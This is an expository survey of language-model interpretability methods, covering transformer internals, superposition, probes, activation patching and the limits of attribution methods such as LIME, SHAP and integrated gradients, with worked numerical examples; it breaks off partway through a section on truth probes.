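# Tools and methods for interpreting language models and evaluating their internals on large datasets

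## What happens inside a language model, and what is there to interpret?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Its developers choose the architecture and the training procedure, but training adjusts the billions of numerical weights that determine the model's computation. When the model runs, it uses those weights to turn the text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and then into scores. Nobody can read their meaning directly, so the field of interpretability tries to explain what activations represent and how they lead to the output. One branch of the field is mechanistic interpretability. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that branch, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) reserve the name for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes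 on them to establish cause and effect.

One reason to interpret language models is practical. Two models can give identical answers on a test while one uses a rule that carries over to new cases and the other uses a shortcut that does not, and we cannot tell which is which from the answers alone. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied a small case of this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from Anthropic, the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Or its training might have included so many similar sentences that it learned to go straight from "Dallas" and "capital" to "Austin".

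### One sentence through a transformer

Claude, like GPT and Gemini, is a decoder-only transformer, which *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes as the standard architecture. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens. Suppose that each word in the example sentence is one token and the colon is another, for a total of ten. The model looks up each token in an embedding table, which holds a learned vector for every token in the vocabulary. Both occurrences of "the" get the same vector, apart from any position information the architecture adds. Nothing at this stage connects "Dallas" with the rest of the sentence.

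From here on, each of the ten positions has a running vector, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, put its length at hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. The model then applies a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96), and each layer adds to the stream twice. With $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it enters layer $\ell$:

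$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

This leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which most analyses fold into the neighbouring weights.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ is a set of attention heads that run in parallel, and only they move information between positions. At "is", a head computes a query vector from the stream and takes its dot product with a key vector from every position up to and including "is". A softmax turns the results into weights that sum to one, such as 0.7 on "Dallas", 0.2 on "state", and 0.1 spread over the other positions. The head uses these weights to average the value vectors from the same positions, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream at "is". Separate weight matrices determine which positions a head attends to and what information it copies from them.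 Each head works in a small space, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can copy only a small part of the information at each position.

$\mathrm{MLP}$ is the feed-forward block. It treats each position on its own, whereas heads draw on the current position and all earlier ones, a contrast that *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) spells out. In its classic form it computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

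Each row of $W_1$ defines one neuron. To get the neuron's activation, the model takes the dot product of that row with the stream, adds a bias, and applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then adds the matching column of $W_2$, multiplied by its activation, to the stream. A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Newer models use variants of both blocks, but these still read from the stream and add to it.

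After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix $W_U$. This yields one number, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the Dallas sentence, "Austin" gets the highest probability. Without the layers, the model would multiply the embedding of "is" directly by $W_U$, and its prediction could reflect only which words tend to follow "is". Elhage and colleagues give "Barack" followed by "Obama" as an example of what this direct path can capture.

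Since every layer only adds, the final vector is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left( \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell) \right)$$

Researchers can therefore ask how much a given block added to the logit for "Austin". But each term depends on the ones before it, so the terms are not independent causes.

### One row per token, one column per dimension

Now save the vectors instead of throwing them away. For a model whose stream has 4,096 dimensions, part of the record after one of the middle layers might look like this (the numbers are invented):

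| Text | Token | Dim. 1 | Dim. 2 | Dim. 3 | … | Dim. 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | containing | 0.31 | −1.20 | 0.08 | … | 0.44 |
| 1 | Dallas | 2.07 | 0.15 | −0.63 | … | −0.09 |
| 1 | is | −0.52 | 0.88 | 1.94 | … | 0.27 |
| 2 | The | 0.11 | −0.36 | 0.70 | … | −1.15 |

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) denotes the row for position $i$ at layer $l$ as the vector $x_i^l$. A thousand texts of a thousand tokens each give a million rows per layer, so a model with 32 layers gives 32 such tables, or about 131 billion numbers. Feed-forward neurons give similar tables with about four times as many columns. Attention weights do not fit this format because each head produces a token-by-token matrix for every text.

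Most of the field's methods operate on this table. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the text from a row. A lens turns a row into scores over the vocabulary. A sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions without labels and rebuilds each row from a few of them. Activation patching overwrites a row in the middle of a run, then runs the remaining layers on the result.

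Attention heads move information only from earlier positions to later ones, so the row for "Dallas" depends on its own token and all those before it, but on none after it. Two texts that open with the same nine tokens therefore have the same first nine rows.

The columns are harder to interpret, because no operation on the residual stream singles out one coordinate. If we rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model's outputs would be identical but the numbers in the table would be entirely different. Elhage and colleagues call this having no privileged basis, and it gives us no reason to expect column 17, for example, to stand for anything. Feed-forward neurons are different because $\sigma$ acts on each of them separately, so it makes sense to ask what a neuron's column means, though the answer is usually messy.

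### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron or head is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Lindsey and colleagues consider this typical of neurons in language models. If such a neuron fires on "Dallas", its firing alone doesn't show that the model has represented a city.

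The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction instead of its own neuron and letting the directions overlap. Dimensions are certainly scarce, since halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have added to the residual stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea by fitting three colours on a plane whose two axes stand for two neurons. Each colour is an arrow of length one. Red points right, green points up and to the left, and blue points down and to the left, with 120 degrees between each pair. Their coordinates are $(1, 0)$, $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. To store a mixture, we add the arrows in proportion. To find out how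 much red is in it, we take its dot product with the red arrow and set negative results to zero.

The scheme recovers pure red exactly, because the dot products are 1 for red and −½ for green and blue, and the ReLU sets the negatives to zero. Red plus green maps to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$, which reads as half red, half green and no blue, so the scheme recovers the right colours at half strength. With all three colours present, different mixtures can map to the same point. Equal parts of red, green and blue cancel to the origin, which makes white indistinguishable from black. A dark red with a third of the full amount maps to the same point as salmon, which has full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If no more than two colours ever occur together, each point corresponds to only one mixture.

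The axes of the same sheet behave like polysemantic neurons, because neither corresponds to a single colour. The horizontal coordinate goes up with red and down with both green and blue, and the vertical coordinate goes up with green and down with blue.

Training produces arrangements of this kind without anyone designing them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing at the corners of a pentagon.

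Real models have far more room. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $d$. The number of features that can be active together is more tightly limited. For well-spread directions, Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that a readout like the one for colours recovers which of $n$ features are active, with high probability, as long as the active features are chosen at random and number at most on the order of $d/\log n$. Guaranteeing recovery for every possible combination lowers that limit to the order of $\sqrt d$. With 4,096 dimensions and a million features, and ignoring constant factors, the two limits are roughly 300 and 64 active features.

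Superposition can happen, and it is useful to a network when features are sparse. It is less certain that it explains what people see in large models. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had enough neurons for every feature. There is also good evidence that some concepts do not correspond to a single direction. Whether or not superposition is the explanation, looking at one neuron at a time is a poor way to interpret a model's activations.

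### Attribution, reading and intervention

A researcher can ask three questions about "Austin", and papers often describe the answer to one in terms that belong to another.

Attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP score each input token by how much it influenced the output. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" changes the answer to "Sacramento", so "Dallas" clearly mattered. But a high score for "Dallas" doesn't show whether the model used the two-step route or the memorised shortcut, because it relates the input to the output without describing the computation between them. Researchers can also compute attribution scores for internal parts of the model, but these reveal only part of that computation.

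Reading means finding out what an activation encodes, such as whether anything in the middle layers stands for Texas. Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for the model's feed-forward neurons, made up of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at a time. They labelled features by looking at the texts on which each was active. On the Dallas prompt, a group of Texas features was active.

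Evidence of this sort is correlational. The researcher observes which activations vary with a given property of the text, but other properties vary too. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. Suppose an activation $h$ at some layer predicts whether the model refuses a prompt, so that $p(\text{refusal} \mid h) \neq p(\text{refusal})$. Refusal is then decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer helps cause refusal. An earlier layer might encode, for instance, that the prompt mentions a weapon, which affects $h$ and also leads to refusal by a route that bypasses $h$.

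Researchers use intervention to find which parts produce the behaviour. They set the activation to a chosen value $\tilde h$ and compare $p(\text{refusal} \mid do(h := \tilde h))$ with the ordinary refusal rate. The text, the weights and the earlier layers stay the same, so any change in the output comes from the edit, which makes the evidence causal. Lindsey and colleagues kept the Dallas prompt unchanged, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California features found with the Oakland prompt. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce. They conclude that the two-step route is real and coexists with a shortcut.

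*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports an experiment that both read and changed a model's activations. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered "Soccer", a lens showed that word in its activations. When the researchers swapped the soccer component for a rugby one, the model answered "Rugby".

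The features a probe relies on are not always the ones that matter to the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) removed features from a model that judged statements true or false. Removing features that mattered to both a truth probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

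A successful intervention shows what one edit does on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may also be involved, and the effect may not hold on new prompts. Published cases also make the methods look somewhat better than they are. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the Dallas sentence is one of the successes.

### How the field got here

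Early researchers inspected the insides of language models by hand. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks, a type of sequence model older than the transformer, to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. They then coloured the text by the value of single memory cells. One cell tracked the position within a line, others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and another rose with the indentation of the code. The quotation cell held its value for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. Between 2016 and 2019, probing became the main method. Researchers used it to find many kinds of information in activations, from syntactic categories to sentence length, mostly without establishing whether the models used that information.

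Transformers were introduced in 2017 and BERT, a transformer that encodes text, in 2018, and their attention weights seemed to explain their outputs without further analysis. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019) introduced a tool for drawing these weights. The large version of BERT produces 384 attention patterns for every input, and some heads in such models had patterns that were easy to recognise, such as one in GPT-2 that linked "She" to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". Critics objected the same year that attention is not explanation. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) write in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attention indicates where information may go, but not always what the information is or whether the prediction depends on it. Mechanistic interpretability grew out of work on image networks around 2020 and reached language models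 with the 2021 framework of Elhage and colleagues, which dealt mainly with toy transformers that had at most two layers and no feed-forward blocks. By mid-2024 sparse autoencoders could extract features from models with billions of parameters, and the Dallas study of 2025 worked on a commercial model. Evaluation has advanced more slowly, and Barez and colleagues, whose survey runs to mid-2026, count it among the field's most pressing open problems, since researchers still often accept an explanation because it is plausible.

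## Why do general explanation tools such as LIME and SHAP fall short on text?

Researchers designed attribution methods such as LIME and SHAP for machine learning in general, not specifically for text. LIME only requires running a model on altered inputs, so it can explain a credit decision, an image label or the classification of a film review. This works reasonably well when it is clear how to alter the input. For example, a bank can replace an applicant's income with the average income and still have a plausible applicant. Text is harder to alter this way because there is no average word to substitute for a word like "not".

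Two words are enough to show how the methods work. Suppose a sentiment model gives positive scores to praise and negative scores to criticism, and we run it on every subset of the phrase "not good" (the scores are invented):

| Words kept | Score |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| "not" | −0.1 |
| "good" | +0.8 |
| "not good" | −0.6 |

Below, $v(S)$ is the model's score when only the words in the set $S$ remain.

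### Four ways to score a word

The simplest method is occlusion, which removes one word at a time and records the change in the model's score. Removing "not" takes the score from −0.6 to +0.8, so "not" gets −1.4. Removing "good" takes it from −0.6 to −0.1, so "good" gets −0.5. These values add up to −1.9, although the whole phrase changed the model's score by only −0.6. The total is too large because it counts the effect of the two words appearing together twice, once for each word.

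Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied occlusion to recurrent networks that classified film reviews. Words such as "masterpiece" and "dreadful" ranked near the top for importance. Other words had negative importance, meaning the networks did better without them. One was "skip", in a favourable review that told readers to skip work to see the film. Sorting by negative importance revealed contexts the networks handled badly, including irony and concessions.

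LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, removes many words at once and fits a simple model to the results:

1. Write the text as a list of ones, one for each distinct word.
2. Set random selections of the ones to zero, delete those words, and run the model $f$ on each altered text $z$.
3. Weight each altered text by its similarity to the original $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the cosine distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls.
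4. Choose at most $K$ words and fit a linear model $g$ that minimises $\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,(f(z) - g(z'))^2$, where $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros for $z$.

The coefficients of $g$ are the explanation. No linear model can reproduce the table for "not good". If we weight the four texts equally and allow a constant term, the best fit gives "not" −0.75 and "good" +0.15, and it is off by 0.325 on each score. If we instead weight the texts with two, one and no words by 1, ½ and ¼, the coefficients become −0.97 and −0.07, so the coefficient of "good" changes sign. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a linear explanation may not be faithful where the model is strongly non-linear even near the input, and they suggest reporting how well the explanation fits.

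Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. Here the players are words. We add the words one at a time in every possible order and average the change that each word makes when it arrives. For a set $N$ of $n$ words,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

Two words can be added in two orders. "Not" changes the score by −0.1 if it is added first and by −1.4 if it is added after "good", so its value is the average, −0.75. "Good" changes the score by +0.8 if it is added first and by −0.5 after "not", so its value is +0.15. The values add up to −0.6, the total change from adding both words.

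In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on this formula. They proved that Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties. The scores sum to the output, absent features get zero, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. They also found the weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. A text that keeps $k$ of its $n$ words gets weight $(n-1)/\left[\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)\right]$. The resulting method, Kernel SHAP, estimates the values from a sample of subsets.

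Integrated gradients uses the model's derivatives instead. A plain gradient can be misleading where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there gives $x$ no credit. Their remedy is to add up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

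$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, $x$ is the list of token embeddings, the baseline is often all zeros, and a token's score is the sum over its embedding's dimensions. The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For "not good", we can extend the table to a smooth function, $F(a,b) = -0.1a + 0.8b - 1.3ab$, where $a$ and $b$ run from 0 (word absent) to 1 (word present). Along the diagonal $a = b = \alpha$, the derivative for "not" is $-0.1 - 1.3\alpha$, which integrates to −0.75, and "good" again gets +0.15.

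### The interaction disappears

These scores hide the one thing that matters about the phrase, which is that "not" reverses "good". The size of that effect is

$$v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good}) + v(\varnothing) = -1.3$$

The Shapley formula splits the interaction between the two words evenly, adding −0.65 to each word's individual effect. A cruder model with no interactions, which always adds −0.75 for "not" and +0.15 for "good", would have the same Shapley values for this phrase. That model would rate "not bad" as worse than "bad", but nobody could predict this from the Shapley values.

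SHAP has an extension that reports interactions between pairs of features, which *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* describes for tables of patient data. But a text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs, and many constructions involve more than two words. Another approach is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature cannot capture even some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, but group scores can. Treating "not good" as one unit worth −0.6 would fix our example, but a person or another algorithm has to find the right groups in every new sentence.

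### Deleted words leave unnatural text

All of this assumes that $v(S)$ is known. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's average output over inputs that contain the features in $S$, which for text would mean all the plausible ways to complete the remaining words. That is hard to compute, so the usual shortcut treats features as independent, which words in a sentence aren't. In practice, people delete the missing words or replace them with a mask token or a zero vector. If the score then drops, it may be because the lost word carried evidence or simply because the altered input is strange.

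Models behave strangely on fragments. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) repeatedly removed the least important word from an input for as long as the prediction stayed the same. People were less accurate on the reduced inputs, even though the models' predictions had not changed. Further training that made the models less certain about such inputs reduced the problem. These models date from 2018, but even a larger model's output on a fragment is weak evidence of how it processes the full sentence.

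One solution is to mask words only in models that were trained on masked text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts masking as a valid intervention only for such models, which rules it out for most chatbots. Another solution is to replace the removed words with natural text. The ReAGent method of Zhao and Shan (2024) uses a second language model, RoBERTa, to propose replacements. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), this produces better perturbations but requires more computation.

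However, natural replacements can hide how much the first model relies on a word. If the surrounding words make "good" likely, the second model will often put back "good" or a synonym, and the word will look unimportant. *ICE* (2026) compares deletion with filling gaps from retrieved text, and reports faithfulness scores from 12.0% to 82.7% across languages and the two procedures. In Hindi, switching from deletion to filling raised GPT-2's score from 65.4% to 68.8% but lowered Llama 3.1's to 35.1%, a level the paper calls anti-faithful.

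### Insertion and deletion tests

The standard tests of faithfulness share this weakness. A deletion test masks the highest-scoring tokens and measures the fall in the output, and an insertion test starts from the masked text and puts them back. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026), which applies both to a classifier that looks for signs of dementia in text, defines them as

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{del}} = P_{\mathrm{original}} - P_{\mathrm{masked}}, \qquad \Delta_{\mathrm{ins}} = P_{\mathrm{restored}} - P_{\mathrm{masked}}$$

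If the scores are faithful, both differences should be positive. Many papers remove or restore tokens in order of score and report the area under the resulting curve. Two related metrics are comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing the top tokens lowers the output, and sufficiency, which measures how much of the output remains when only those tokens are kept.

Because the masked texts are unnatural, a method can do well on the deletion test by finding the tokens whose removal leaves the most confusing text. Occlusion has a further advantage because it chooses tokens by almost the same measurement that the test uses. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate the effects of perturbed data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they argued from axioms instead.

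Large language models are also hard to explain because they can answer using what they learned in training instead of the text they are given. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) finds that comprehensiveness stays limited for every method tested, since a model still writes plausible text after the relevant sentences are removed. A sentence may therefore seem unnecessary even when the model's answer came from it. Evaluations can also be small, as in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which covers six models but only seven prompts.

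Test cases with a known answer help somewhat. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that a faithfulness score near zero could mean that the attribution is bad or that the test can't detect a good one. To tell these apart, the paper pairs sentences containing exactly one sentiment word with copies that lack only that word. Removing a positive word should lower the sentiment score, so a test that misses the change is faulty. This calibrates the test for sentences where a single word determines the sentiment, but not for phrases like "not good", where the sentiment depends on both words together.

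### The points between embeddings are not words

Integrated gradients doesn't delete words, but it also relies on unnatural inputs. It follows a straight line from zero to a word's embedding, and the vector halfway to "good", for example, doesn't correspond to any word. The model never receives such vectors in normal use, yet its gradients there count towards the score. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) cites two attempts to fix this, Discretized Integrated Gradients (2021) and Sequential Integrated Gradients (2023), and notes that a different path changes the scores.

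The path is especially troublesome in mixture-of-experts models, where a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. As the input moves along the path, the router switches between blocks, causing jumps in the output that the gradients don't capture. Nguyen measured how much of the output change the scores failed to account for in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model of this type. Over 60 questions, the median shortfall was 56% with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200, so adding steps did not reliably reduce it. Fixing the router's choices to those it made on the real input reduced the shortfall to 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200.

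So the axiom used to justify integrated gradients fails on this model. The rankings were still informative, beating random orderings on 91% of output tokens in a deletion test and 78% in an insertion test. The size of the shortfall correlated only weakly with these results (−0.26 and −0.22). Both tests have the flaws described above, but random rankings are tested on the same kind of unnatural text, so the comparison is still some evidence that the rankings are informative.

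### Word pieces and generated text

Tokenizers often split words into pieces that mean nothing by themselves. The *INTERPRETO* library (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) uses whole words as its default unit because people find subword scores hard to interpret. (Captum, Inseq and Ferret also apply attribution to text.) Merging the pieces makes the scores easier to read but doesn't fully fix them. According to *ICE*, splitting words too finely dilutes the score of each piece. That explains only part of the problem, since GPT-2's gradient-based scores reached 66% faithfulness in Hindi, which it splits into 8.1 times as many tokens, but only 15.8% in French, which it splits into 1.8 times as many.

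Generated text is even further from what these methods were built to explain. A classifier has one output to explain, but a language model makes a new prediction for every token it writes, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Explaining all these predictions naturally produces a matrix of scores, with a row for every output token and a column for every token that came before it. A 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer produce more than 1.1 million scores.

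Such a matrix is easy to misread. Nguyen describes a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Most of the score for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", because those words make an adjective likely, but someone who wants to know where the meaning came from needs the score for "black". On 120 short factual questions, the words the model had already generated received 29% of the total attribution and the question received 25%. Another 36% went to the formatting tokens of the chat template, much of it to a marker at the start of the text that carries no content.

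Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such figures that the prompt hardly mattered. To avoid it, Nguyen proposes stating which quantity the scores explain, what stays fixed and which tokens can receive credit. When the generated words were held fixed and could not receive credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens correlated at only 0.63 with the earlier ranking, and nearly half of the top five tokens changed.

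Holding the generated words fixed also hides any influence that passes through them, as when a model writes down an intermediate result and then uses it. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) introduces CAGE, which connects the rows of the matrix into a graph and traces influence back through the generated tokens to the prompt. On 500 examples from two question-answering datasets, CAGE beat row-by-row attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%, which is consistent with intermediate steps mattering more there.

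### The cost of long inputs

Exact Shapley values require the model's score on all $2^n$ subsets of an input's $n$ tokens. That is about a million runs for 20 tokens and a 617-digit number of runs for 2,048 tokens, so practical tools sample instead. Poché and colleagues put a typical attribution at 10 to 100 forward passes or 5 to 20 gradient computations, and Sundararajan and colleagues put integrated gradients at 20 to 300 gradient calls. This much computation is feasible, but a hundred random subsets of a long document provide little information about any single token.

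Methods designed for language models do better, although few papers report both computing time and faithfulness. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses second derivatives, which measure how one token's effect depends on another. On inputs of 2,048 tokens, the full method took 1,230 seconds per 1,000 examples and scored 0.58 on faithfulness, measured by how far the output falls when the top-ranked tokens are removed. Splitting each input into overlapping windows cut the time to 690 seconds and the score to 0.54. Using windows with a faster approximation of the second derivatives took 580 seconds and recovered some of the lost quality. But 2,048 tokens is only a few pages, much less than current models accept, and a window cannot capture a dependence between the first page and the last.

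The alternative is to score fewer, larger units. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines context attribution as giving one score to each unit in the prompt, such as a retrieved document or an earlier message. One common way to check the scores is to remove the top-ranked units and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. Another tests whether the scores predict the effects of removing various combinations of units. A prompt is still natural when documents are missing, so scoring larger units avoids most of the trouble with fragments. Answers from the model's memory remain a problem, and so does the choice of measure. In the sentence-level study, plain string matching did well on one similarity measure only because it picked sentences that shared words with the answer.

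### Disagreement between methods, and the impossibility theorems

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree, although they agreed on "not good". For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, the smaller variable, whereas Shapley values give half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Uniqueness proofs can't settle which method to prefer, because each method is unique only under its own axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, and it provides new sets of axioms that only integrated gradients satisfies.

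The differences are large on real text. *DMDIntel* (2026) reports that integrated gradients, applied to hate-speech classifiers, tends to pick out a few openly toxic words and overlook the context that makes a remark hateful. Even a single method can give different results depending on how the output is measured. Nguyen used integrated gradients to explain the same output token's raw logit, probability and log probability, with the model and text unchanged. The resulting rankings of the prompt tokens correlated at between 0.47 and 0.62. Barez and colleagues add that some attribution methods barely react to changes in the model's parameters, which disqualifies them as explanations of that model.

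A feature can also get a high score without being related to the right answer. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise and a second contains only the same noise. A good model subtracts the second from the first, so the second gets a large score even though it has no relation to the target. Statisticians call the second measurement a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients among the methods that give such variables weight. These scores correctly reflect that the model uses the variable, but it is a mistake to read them as evidence that the variable is related to the target.

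Bilodeau and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). Their theorems cover methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy. Under these conditions, someone who uses the scores to infer how the model behaves can do no better than random guessing.

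An example with one variable shows why. Suppose a model outputs 0 at the baseline $x = 0$ and 1 at the input $x = 1$. Completeness forces the score for $x$ to be 1, however the output behaves in between. One model's output might rise steadily through $x = 1$ and beyond. Another's might rise to 1.5 and then fall, passing through 1 at $x = 1$. Increasing $x$ slightly from 1 raises the first output and lowers the second, but the attribution is the same for both. A rich model class contains both models, so the attribution alone can't determine which way the output will change.

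Some attributions may still be accurate, and the theorems do not cover every method. The plain gradient, for example, is not complete, and it would tell these two models apart. Bilodeau and colleagues ran their experiments on tables and images, so we don't yet know how often the worst case arises in language models. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model about it repeatedly. To find out whether a sentiment model handles negation, we would run it on "good", "not good", "bad", "not bad" and a few hundred similar pairs instead of using attribution.

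### The dispute over attention weights

For several years, many researchers treated attention weights as attributions because the model already computes them. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, called attention perhaps the most widespread form of interpretability for sequence models.

Jain and Wallace objected to treating attention weights as explanations in "Attention is not Explanation" (2019). They studied recurrent networks with an attention layer and found that the weights often correlated weakly with gradient and occlusion scores. They could also construct very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year with "Attention is not not Explanation". They argued that weights swapped in after training are not weights the network would have learned together with its other parameters, and that a valid explanation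 doesn't have to be the only one. They also argued that whether attention explains a prediction depends on what one means by an explanation.

Neither side won outright, but practice has moved towards the critics. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* describes raw attention as efficient but not always faithful, and favors variants that combine it with gradients. Raw attention is also hard to interpret in deep transformers because, by the middle layers, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information that earlier heads copied from "not", so a large weight on that position can't be attributed to the word "good" alone.

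### Where attribution still serves well

As the Dallas example showed, even a perfect attribution does not explain the computation between input and output. Barez and colleagues note that applying the same formulas to neurons or layers does not remove the doubts about reliability. They recommend input attribution for triage, debugging and initial audits, but consider it insufficient for explaining the computation.

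LIME can help find faults that accuracy scores miss. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it was relying on words from message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Testing on held-out posts didn't reveal the problem because they had the same headers. LIME suited this case because the classifier had a single output, treated the text as an unordered collection of words, and had a fault that was visible in individual words. The fault was also easy to confirm without LIME, by counting how often "Posting" occurred in each class.

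## How can one test whether a model's activations hold a given piece of information?

Attribution doesn't show what information a model computes between its input and output, such as whether a statement is false. A common way to look for such information is to train a probe to predict it from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the activations must contain something correlated with that information.

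### Training a probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed for truth. They took statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each labelled true or false, and ran them through Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers. At every layer they saved the activation at the final full stop, because only the last position can draw on the whole sentence. This gave them 4,096 numbers per statement and layer. For each layer they subtracted the average activation $\mu$ and fitted a logistic regression:

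$$p(\text{true} \mid h) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the probe's weights $w$ and leaves the language model unchanged. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far an activation lies along it. For a property with many values, such as part of speech, a linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$, where $A$ has one row per value.

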